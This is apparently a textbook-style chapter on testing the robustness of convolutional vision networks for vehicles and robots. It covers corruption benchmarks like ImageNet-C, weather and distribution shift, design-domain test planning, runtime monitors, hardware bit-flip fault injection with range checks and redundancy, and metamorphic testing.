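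The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a chequerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Simulations extended the result to speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour.

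A striped fence can cause the same kind of error without an attacker, so tests of a stereo system should include ordinary repeating patterns at known distances. Replacing a learned model with a classical algorithm would not solve the problem, because the classical algorithms fail too. Existing defences did not work, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose checking how similar the competing matches are and suppressing distances based on an ambiguous match.

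## Image corruptions and changes of setting

Convolutional networks can also fail without an attacker. Fog, a dirty lens or heavy compression damages the image, and engineers call this damage a corruption. Networks can also fail after a change of setting, which is one form of distribution shift. For example, a car that crosses into another country may miss a bus because buses look different there, even with a clean lens and good light.

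A failure is due to a corruption, rather than a change of setting, if the network would answer correctly once the photograph was perfectly restored. The distinction matters for testing because a program can add noise or blur to any labelled photograph without changing its label, whereas a new city, scanner or season requires new photographs and usually new labels. Snow belongs to both groups, since falling flakes hide parts of the scene, while white roads and winter coats change the scene itself. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2, as Wang and colleagues describe it, puts both groups under "corruption robustness", which makes it easy to run the noise and blur tests and overlook changes of setting.

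### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard corruption test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. Three types add noise, four blur the image, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The other four lower the contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or apply JPEG compression.

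Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, the CNN behind the 2012 breakthrough. If E_s,c is the network's error rate for corruption c at severity s, and A_s,c is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + … + A_5,c)

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. Here is an invented case with two corruptions. All figures are percentages.

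| | Network's errors | AlexNet's errors | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 (sum 200) | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 (sum 400) | 50 |
| Noise | 40, 55, 70, 85, 90 (sum 340) | 60, 75, 90, 100, 100 (sum 425) | 80 |

The network's mCE is 65%, which means that it makes about two thirds as many errors as AlexNet. It mislabels 54% of the images.

A network can lower its mCE by being more accurate on every image, corrupted or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative corruption error, which subtracts the error on clean images. If the clean error is 24% for the network and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (200 − 120) / (400 − 220), or 44%, for fog, and (340 − 120) / (425 − 220), or 107%, for noise. A value above 100% means that the corruption raised the network's error more than it raised AlexNet's. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%,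 so its advantage over AlexNet came from better general accuracy, not better resistance to corruption.

Scores have improved since then. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), Yang and colleagues measured an mCE of 66.5% for a ResNet-50 with modern training and 53.6% for ConvNeXt. Their method keeps the half of a network's earliest filters whose responses change least under corruption and replaces the rest with flipped or transposed copies of those it keeps. It lowered ConvNeXt's mCE to 50.7%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84.0% to 82.9%.

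Object detectors still lose about half their precision on corrupted images. Yang and colleagues report that on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled boxes around objects, corruption cut the average precision of YOLOv8s from 46.1% to 25.5%, and that of the older Faster R-CNN from 37.6% to 17.5%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because the score would then overstate how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. They provide four other corruptions for tuning. A company that trains a network on simulated fog should likewise keep some kinds of corruption out of training so that it can test on them.

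### Why training against noise can hurt in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains part of the pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next. To find which frequencies a corruption C occupies, the researchers calculate the spectrum of C(X) − X, the difference between the corrupted image and the clean image X.

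Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, so noise overwhelms the fine detail first. Blur also mainly affects fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

Networks can learn to classify images from their low or high spatial frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies left, when the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50% with only high frequencies, which people could barely see.

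This suggests how training with added noise could make a network less accurate in fog. The noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend on coarse patterns of light and dark, which fog alters. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet in percent, averaged over five severities of each corruption. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image transformations, from which the researchers had removed changes of brightness and contrast.

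| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 44.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| With added noise | 74.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| AutoAugment | 77.3 | 58.0 | 65.3 | 56.6 |

Training on noisy images raised accuracy on noise by 25 points but lowered it in fog by 10. AutoAugment raised accuracy on noise by less but improved it in every column of the table. This favours varied training over training against one kind of damage.

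Yin and colleagues checked this more directly by adding one wave at a time to the test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest, as the account predicts.

The account fails for fog, which is a low-frequency corruption. The researchers trained a network on random noise with the same spectrum as fog, expecting better results in fog, but accuracy on the foggiest CIFAR-10 images fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of an image's content. Another likely reason is that fog fades the whole scene towards grey, while the noise adds blotches unrelated to the scene.

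Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture. A developer therefore can't infer these frequencies from the architecture alone, and should repeat the fog and contrast tests after any change meant to reduce sensitivity to noise.

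### Detectors in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

Programs that draw fog over a photograph only imitate bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) used real driving images instead. It trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them, without further training, on 3,134 images from another dataset, ACDC, taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Each detector's score was its average precision, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. The last four columns give the percentage of the clear-weather score that each detector lost.

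| Detector | Clear-weather score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR (a transformer) | 28.0 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

Every detector lost at least half its score at night. But that loss depends heavily on just 57 buses and 22 trucks in the night images, which together count for half the score. YOLO11m found only five of the trucks. For cars and people alone, its score fell by 27% at night. That is still serious, because its recall for people, the share of labelled people it found, fell from 55% to 36%.

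The two datasets differ in place and camera as well as conditions: BDD100K shows American roads and ACDC mostly Swiss ones. The comparison therefore does not support Mahin and colleagues' claim that the losses come entirely from the conditions. The bus results suggest that the other differences matter. YOLO11m scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, though with only 23 buses, and lost more than half its bus score in rain and snow. Fog is unlikely to make buses easier to detect, so the difference probably reflects which buses were in the pictures, how far away they were, or chance. Testing on clear days along the Swiss routes, with the same camera, would separate the effect of the weather from that of the country.

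The ranking also depends on the measure used. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score in bad conditions (80%, compared with 75% for YOLO11m), and Mahin and colleagues call it the most robust. But YOLO11m had the higher average score in those conditions, 50.9% against 45.0%. A driver benefits from the detector that finds more pedestrians in the rain, even if its performance drops more from clear weather. DETR's clear-weather score is so low that it was probably trained inadequately, so its result is weak evidence about transformers.

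### ImageNetV2

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep the setting the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Most classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 new images. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

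Chance cannot explain this, since the sampling error was about one point. Another suspect was overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used to choose their designs for years. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. The new accuracy followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

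Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels. An accuracy figure for a medical or driving product may depend just as much on how the team discarded unclear images.

### Why synthetic scores predict natural shift only partly

The straight line gives a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

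ρ = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the old images

A network with 80% accuracy on the old images should reach 68.6% on the new ones, according to Recht and colleagues' fitted line. If it reaches 70%, the 1.4-percentage-point difference is its effective robustness.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks. Among those with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't help reliably. One network trained on 300 million images reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while another trained on the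 same images showed no improvement.

A weak correlation here is unsurprising, because the ImageNetV2 photographs are mostly undamaged and a network that copes well with blur has no obvious advantage on them. Corruption scores should predict performance in real bad weather better, because the damage is at least similar. Yang and colleagues' results can be used to check this. They applied their method to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions, first on synthetic corruptions of the Cityscapes dataset and then on the real conditions in ACDC.

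| Network | Gain on synthetic corruptions | Gain in real fog, night, rain and snow |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |

All six networks improved on the synthetic test, but four barely changed in real conditions, including the one with the largest synthetic gain. Real rain causes road reflections and headlight glare, which a program that corrupts daytime photographs does not add. All six networks did worst at night, and darkening a daytime photograph would not add the light from street lamps.

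Taori and colleagues found that some corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents a method for selecting a set of corruptions that predicts natural robustness better than the standard benchmarks do. However, training on corruptions that predict natural robustness does not necessarily improve it, as networks trained on brightness changes or blur gained little on new datasets.

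Synthetic tests are still useful for finding weaknesses with little effort, since a network that fails in mild simulated blur will probably fail in real blur. Passing them is much weaker evidence that the network will work in practice, so a developer also needs to test it on real images from each important condition.

### From the operational design domain to a list of tests

The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a product is meant to work, so it is the natural source of test conditions. Suppose a car's ODD allows three kinds of light (day, dusk, night), four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog, snow) and three kinds of road, and the lens may be clean or dirty. This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, and testing each with 500 images would take 36,000 images.

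If that is too many, 12 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values at least once, such as night with rain or fog with a dirty lens. Testing these combinations finds faults that depend on two factors but can miss a fault that depends on three, such as one that appears only with a dirty lens at night in the rain. Testers should therefore add any combination of three that looks dangerous. They should also test conditions just outside the ODD, where the system should detect the problem and slow down or hand over control.

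Language models can help draw up the list. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to pick suitable corruptions from a fixed menu, based on a description of each of six uses. The model chose clouds for satellite images and grid-like distortion for factory inspection, and its choices were stable over ten repetitions. Such a list can reveal a forgotten condition, but it doesn't establish how often that condition occurs. The paper also scores networks by the share of corrupted copies that they label differently from the original. Like consistency under shifts, this score needs no human labels but doesn't show whether the network's labels are right.

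When testers simulate several kinds of damage together, the order in which they apply them changes the resulting image. If noise raises one pixel by 8, a later blur with weights (¼, ½, ¼) reduces that increase to 4, whereas blurring before adding the noise leaves it at 8. The realistic order is the one in which damage occurs when a camera takes and stores a picture: fog, then the lens, then the sensor, then compression.

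### Calibrating severity

"Severity 3" has no fixed meaning. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much two programs called "Gaussian blur" change the same photographs. The approximate results below are converted from their measure into typical pixel error, in brightness steps out of 255.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
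|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur from the ImageNet-C family | 11 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| Blur from an image-quality test set | 0 | 4 | 11 | 16 | 22 |

Severity 3 in one program equals severity 1 in the other. Levels within one program can also be out of order. The ImageNet-C program that stretches small regions changed pixels less at severity 3 than at severity 1. This program also moves objects without moving the reference boxes, the same mistake that can invalidate a shift test.

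These tools may also contain software faults. Five of the 24 programs in the image-quality set, including the one for impulse noise, made virtually no measurable change to the images at any severity, so a network would pass those tests whether or not it could handle the corruption. The JPEG compression program in the same set changed images so drastically, even at its mildest level, that its code probably contains an error. Testers can catch both problems by measuring the difference between the clean and corrupted images before the test.

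Pixel error still does not show whether the damage resembles what the product's camera produces. For noise, engineers can photograph a still scene many times at each light level and match the simulated variation to the real variation. Fog has a physical scale. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, and contrast falls exponentially with distance, so an object at distance d in visibility V keeps a share of its contrast equal to

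0.05^(d/V)

In fog, the image of a pedestrian 25 metres away keeps 47% of its contrast when visibility is 100 metres and 2% when visibility is 20 metres. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern that does not depend on distance, so its severity levels do not correspond to visibilities in metres. Real recordings can link test severity to measured visibility. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) supplements synthetic tests with 442 real fog samples from a dataset recorded in northern Europe, with visibility between 20 and 100 metres.

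### Reporting the worst condition

An average over conditions can hide a low score in an important one. YOLO11m averaged 50.9% over Mahin and colleagues' four conditions but scored 31.7% at night. Adding easy conditions also raises the average without changing the worst result.

Small samples make the worst condition look worse than it is. If a network is truly 90% accurate in all 72 combinations and each is tested on 50 images, the lowest of the 72 scores will typically be about 80% by chance alone. Testers should collect new images for the worst few conditions and report the accuracy on those images, along with the number of images.

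### Detecting unfamiliar input while the system runs

No set of tests covers every condition, so many designs add a monitor that raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training images. The simplest kind raises the alarm when the network's highest class probability is below a threshold. Another kind raises it when the image's feature vector is far from those of all the training images.

Testers score a monitor by running it on familiar and unfamiliar images. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the monitor separates the two groups. For a second common measure, testers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. That threshold is too strict for a car, because at ten frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate means an alarm every two seconds on average. One false alarm per hour would require a rate of 1 in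 36,000 frames, and at that setting the monitor will let more unfamiliar images through.

Neither measure shows how many of the network's errors the monitor misses, which is what matters for safety. If a network has learned drains as a shortcut, a chest X-ray that shows a drain resembles its training images, so nothing unusual triggers an alarm when the diagnosis is wrong. Testers should measure the share of wrong answers that raised no alarm in each condition on the list.

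Good calibration, meaning that boxes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, is no substitute for this count. Mahin and colleagues sorted the detectors' boxes into groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (share of boxes in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

The expected calibration error (ECE) of YOLO11m improved from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, even though the detector's precision fell by half. An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 boxes, 950 have a confidence of 0.01 and are all wrong, and 50 have a confidence of 0.9 but only half are right. The ECE is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.03, which is low despite 25 confident errors. The formula also leaves out missed objects, because they have no box and no confidence. Faster R-CNN and DETR were badly calibrated even in clear weather, with ECEs of 0.20 and 0.44, and their calibration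 was worse in every other condition.

A monitor can also account for the consequences of an error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applied this idea to a simulated cruise control that used CNNs to find the lane and the car ahead. A second network learned from past errors to turn each estimate into a range of possible true positions, and the controller acted on the most dangerous one. If the detector reports a gap of 30 metres and the range is 22 to 35, the car brakes as if the gap were 22.

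Of 45 simulated runs in which the original system had become unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe and increased travel time in those runs by only 2.8% on average. The other 12 (27%) stayed unsafe. Miao and colleagues think the true position may have been outside the predicted range in these runs, which would mean the second network was also wrong without any warning. The method covers only the environmental factors that experts list in advance, such as rain or fog, so a condition missing from the list could make both the detector and its correction fail.

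## Hardware faults inside the network

An accuracy test assumes that the chip carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but over years of use it sometimes won't. A neutron from cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory, an unstable supply voltage can corrupt a calculation, and an ageing circuit can leave a bit stuck at 0 or 1. The fault may change a weight, an activation (one value in a feature map) or the control logic that schedules the calculations. Some faults crash the program, which the rest of the system can detect. Others cause silent data corruption, where the network gives a wrong answer with no warning.

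### What one flipped bit does

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit (bit 31), eight exponent bits (30 to 23) and 23 mantissa bits (22 to 0). Its value is normally

(−1)^sign × (1 + mantissa) × 2^(exponent − 127)

where the mantissa is a fraction between 0 and 1. The number 0.5 has a mantissa of 0 and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | −0.5 |
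| 30 (highest exponent bit) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 29 (next exponent bit) | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 1 |
| 22 (highest mantissa bit) | 0.75 |
| 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | 0.50000006 |

Bit 30 is 0 in every number between -2 and 2, which includes nearly all weights, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. The next few exponent bits are usually 1 already, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight towards zero, which does much less harm. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped random bits in the weights of three ImageNet classifiers. Flips in bit 30 caused more than 99% of the resulting misclassifications.

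Many products store weights as 8-bit integers instead. *SANAI* (2026) describes a format in which each weight is an integer from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale factor. Flipping bit j changes the integer by 2^j. If the largest weight is 1, the chip stores 0.5 as 64. Flipping the top bit gives −64, or about −0.5, and flipping the lowest gives 65, or about 0.51. A single flip therefore does far less damage than in floating point. It is also harder to detect, because the faulty weight is still within the normal range.

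### From one weight to a whole feature map

The effect of a flip also depends on whether it hits a weight or an activation. Suppose the filter (−0.5, 0.5) passes over a stripe with brightness values (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and bit 30 flips in one of these numbers. H stands for 1.7 × 10³⁸.

| Location of the fault | Responses | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Second response | 0, H, 0, −0.5 | 0, H, 0, 0 |
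| Fourth response | 0, 0.5, 0, −H | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Weight 0.5 | 0, H, H, −0.5 | 0, H, H, 0 |
| Weight −0.5 | 0, 0.5, −H, −H | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 |

A fault in a response changes one value, but because of weight sharing, a fault in a weight changes every response where the pixel beneath that weight isn't black. In an ordinary photograph, these responses make up almost the whole feature map. The faulty weight also stays in memory and affects every later image until the system reloads the weight.

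The ReLU hides two of these faults completely because the corrupted responses are negative. This depends on the image. With the faulty −0.5, for example, the filter would miss an edge that rises from grey to white. Max pooling hides a corrupted value when a neighbouring value is larger, so it removes small errors but lets very large ones through. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) reports such masking. In its tests of the detector YOLO, about 70% of errors left boxes that overlapped the originals by more than 80%, while about 20% produced the wrong object type or a misplaced box.

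Several faults together are much more harmful than one. Geissler and colleagues injected ten faults per image, restricted to sign and exponent bits. At least half of the labels became wrong when the faults were in weights, and at least 32% when they were in activations.

### Fault-injection campaigns

Engineers measure these effects by causing faults on purpose. They run the healthy network on a set of images and save its outputs, change one bit, run the same images again, compare the results and restore the bit. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, sort the outcomes into three classes:

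- Masked: the output is identical.
- Safe, or tolerable: the label is the same and its confidence changes by less than 5%.
- Unsafe, or critical: the label changes, or its confidence changes by more than 5%.

For a detector, a fault is also critical if it changes the number of objects detected or moves the most confident box by more than 5%. Many other studies count only a changed label or detection as critical, so their rates are not directly comparable.

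Each 32-bit weight has 64 possible permanent faults, because every bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1. ResNet-20, a small CNN with 268,346 weights, therefore has 17.2 million possible faults. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino and NVIDIA injected all of them, running 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for each fault. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* reports that this took 37 days, and that the 141 million faults of a larger network, MobileNetV2, took 54 days.

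Most campaigns inject a random sample instead. For N possible faults, the sample size is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² · p(1 − p)))

where e is the margin of error, p the expected share of critical faults and t a constant that is 2.58 for 99% confidence. If nothing is known about p, testers use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For ResNet-20 and a margin of one percentage point, n is 16,625.

Such a sample puts only 27 faults in ResNet-20's first layer, too few to show whether that layer is especially vulnerable. The researchers therefore sampled every bit position in every layer separately, with more injections where a flip changes the weights most. This took 207,837 injections, or 1.21% of the possible faults, and reduced the average margin for a layer to 0.08 points. Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023), in *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks*, needed only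 0.07% of the possible faults to rate the layers and bits of a much larger network, U-Net, to within one point.

A margin of one point is also too wide when the true rate is about 1%. In the exhaustive runs, 1.16% of faults were critical for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2. The method in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues) starts with a few hundred injections and uses the measured rate as p in the next round. For ResNet-20, it reached a margin of 0.1 points with about 70,000 injections, compared with 1.5 million when p stays at 0.5.

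The results depend on the images as well as the network. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues injected about 9,000 faults into most layers of a digit classifier and of the detector Tiny YOLO. All critical faults were in exponent bits. The digit classifier's convolutional layers were more vulnerable than its fully connected ones, but in Tiny YOLO only the first layer was notably vulnerable. That layer had far more critical faults on a picture of several horses than on the other images, and the faulty network detected a single sheep in that picture. The detector tests used only seven images, so another set might give a different ranking of the layers. The researchers conclude that each network needs its own analysis, and that even updating the weights could change the result.

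### Range checks

The worst bit flips produce enormous values, so a simple limit can stop most of them. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduces Ranger, a method that uses the largest activations recorded on the training data as limits. If a value exceeds its limit while the network is in use, Ranger replaces it with the limit. In one test, a fault changed a driving network's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°.

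Ranger cut the share of faults that caused silent errors from 14.92% to 0.44% in classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in driving networks, while adding about 0.5% more computation. Values in networks without faults rarely exceed Ranger's limits. In VGG-16, they did so in 5 of 50,000 cases.

Geissler and colleagues replaced out-of-range values with zero. For faulty weights, this worked better than Ranger, probably because a faulty weight can push most of a feature map over the limit. Ranger then leaves most of the map at the maximum value, while zeroing removes the false responses. Silent errors fell more than 50-fold for weight faults and more than 38-fold for activation faults. On traffic-camera images, the most common dangerous error from weight faults was labelling a pedestrian as a car, and zeroing prevented over 99% of these cases.

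These results apply to floating-point formats with eight exponent bits. With 8-bit integer weights, a bit flip may never push an activation over its limit, so developers cannot assume that range checks will work as well.

### Test images as a self-test

Some floating-point faults also stay within the normal range. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, built a two-phase detector for them and tested it on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, using 4,160 permanent faults in the weights. In the first phase, the detector adds up the values in each layer's feature maps and stops if the sum is more than six standard deviations above the normal average. In the second, it checks the gap between the two highest class scores. If the gap is small, it runs a few stored test images and raises an alarm if any of their labels has changed.

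The table shows the results as percentages. The last column follows from the measured rate at which healthy images trigger the second phase, 5.5%.

| Test images | Wrong answers covered | Dangerous faults covered | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first phase only) | 98.53 | 17.22 | about 0 |
| 1 | 99.11 | 51.32 | 6 |
| 5 | 99.62 | 86.75 | 28 |
| 9 | 99.66 | 91.67 | 50 |
| 21 | 99.67 | 92.50 | 116 |

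Hard-to-detect faults make up 83% of critical faults when each fault is counted once. The paper puts them at only 1.4%, but that figure matches their share of wrong answers. A flip of bit 30 causes wrong answers on nearly every image, while a hard-to-detect fault changes the label on only a few borderline images, so it could remain in a product for a long time before anybody noticed it.

The 92.5% may be too high because Turco and colleagues used the same 4,160 faults to design and evaluate the detector, though they used separate images. With 21 test images, the detector more than doubles the computation. Since a permanent fault doesn't go away, a system could run the test images at fixed intervals instead. At ten frames per second, running all 21 once a minute would add 3.5% to the computation, but a fault could go undetected for up to a minute.

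Stored weights don't change in use, so a program can also check them more simply, by comparing a checksum of the memory with the original checksum. This detects almost any bit flip, including one that doesn't change the network's output on any test image. Test images are more useful for finding faults in the circuits that do the calculations.

*AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) reviews ways to choose or generate images that test hardware for faults. One method designs pixel values that exercise a graphics processor's multipliers when multiplied by the first layer's weights. The program compares the whole first feature map with a stored copy, which is more sensitive than comparing labels. Six images for ResNet-20 and eight for DenseNet-121 covered about 95% of stuck-at faults in the multipliers, in less than a millisecond.

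Integer weights again make detection harder. Porsia and colleagues cite a test that flipped the top bit of randomly chosen 8-bit weights in a digit classifier. Thirty generated images revealed the faults in only 40% of cases when 0.025% of the weights were faulty, but in every case when 0.4% were.

### Duplication and error-correcting memory

Test images cannot catch a transient fault in a single calculation, because the fault is gone before the test runs. Doing every calculation twice and comparing the results can catch it, but this doubles the computation. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) note in *HarDNN* that Tesla's driving computer has two fully redundant chips.

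Their alternative, which needs less computation, is to duplicate only the filters whose feature maps are most likely to corrupt the output. On average, 30% of feature maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs, so protecting those maps would leave about a quarter of the errors. SqueezeNet did better than average, with a tenth of the errors for 30% more computation. Turco and colleagues report that a later method, which also repeats vulnerable inferences, covers up to 99.78% of wrong answers for 20 to 90% more computation.

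Duplicating a calculation does not help if both copies read the same faulty weight. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) therefore proposes storing the most important weights three times and taking a majority vote among the copies. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory adds a few bits to each stored word, usually enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two.

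*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examines double bit flips because ECC memory cannot correct them. In a driver-assistance system, these flips led to unwanted acceleration, lane departures and collisions. The method searches for the bits and moments where flips do the most harm, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often. ECC would normally detect a double flip and stop the program, so the car also needs to respond safely if the network suddenly stops.

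### From simulated flips to real chips

The share of bit flips that are harmful is similar in small and large networks. For ResNet-20, 1.16% of stuck-at faults were harmful, which corresponds to about 2.3% of actual flips, because half of all stuck-at faults leave the bit at the value it already had. Geissler and colleagues found 1.8 to 2.4% for ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have far more weights. The rate is similar because it depends mostly on the number format, in which one bit out of 32 causes nearly all the harm. The rate does not apply to 8-bit weights, and more flips can occur in a larger network because it occupies more memory.

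Simulations that flip single bits are a poor guide to faults in a chip's control logic. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two generations of NVIDIA graphics processors, which ran YOLO, Faster R-CNN and ResNet in a neutron beam. The exposure was equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. Many silent errors corrupted a whole block of values, because the chip schedules calculations in groups of 32 and a single fault in the scheduler can affect the whole group.

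The researchers then compared simulated single-bit flips in YOLOv3 with a mixture of four simulated fault types, including faults across whole groups. With 32-bit numbers, the mixture caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single-bit flips, and with 16-bit numbers, it caused 3.53 times as many. The mixture's share of critical errors was close to the beam result. The match could be partly luck, since the researchers injected each fault type equally often instead of measuring how often each occurs.

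ECC protected the networks less in the beam tests than its effect on memory would suggest. It lowered the total rate of silent errors by 14 to 22% in the three networks tested with and without it, but did not reduce the critical ones. In YOLOv1, the critical share of silent errors rose from 8% to 61%. This would make critical errors about six times more frequent with ECC, which is hard to explain and may reflect a small number of observed errors. The evidence better supports the conclusion that ECC corrects memory faults, many of which the network would have tolerated anyway, but does not correct faults in the computing and control circuits.

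This weakens the results for range checks and selective duplication, because Chen and colleagues assumed that control logic never fails, and Mahmoud and colleagues assumed that each fault corrupts only one activation. Results from one kind of chip also may not apply to another. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that fault rates measured on reprogrammable chips do not translate directly to finished accelerators. A manufacturer should therefore inject faults into the compressed network it ships, using fault patterns from its own chip's design, and compare the results with those from a beam test of that chip.

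## Generating test images and judging whether there are enough

Labelled photographs are expensive, and most show ordinary scenes that a trained network already handles. Testers therefore look for ways to produce images that make a network fail, and to recognise a failure when nobody has labelled the image. They also have to decide when they have enough images, because a long run of passed tests may only mean that the tests were alike.

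### Metamorphic testing

A metamorphic relation states how the output should respond to a known change of input. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving networks, writes it for a program p as

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) for every input i

where f_I changes the input and f_O changes the output. The paper's example is the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7, but sin(−0.7) has to equal −sin(0.7), so a program that breaks this rule has a bug. The shift sweep for detectors uses the same idea, since the box should move as far as the image does.

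For a network that steers a car, f_I could add light rain to a photograph while f_O leaves the steering angle unchanged. Almost any change in the pixels alters the output slightly, so the tester allows a tolerance of, say, 3 degrees. If the network returns 5° for the dry photograph, then 6° in the rain is a pass and −12° is a failure. The tester can tell that 5° and −12° cannot both be right without knowing the correct angle. But a network that returns 5° for both photographs passes even if the road bends the other way.

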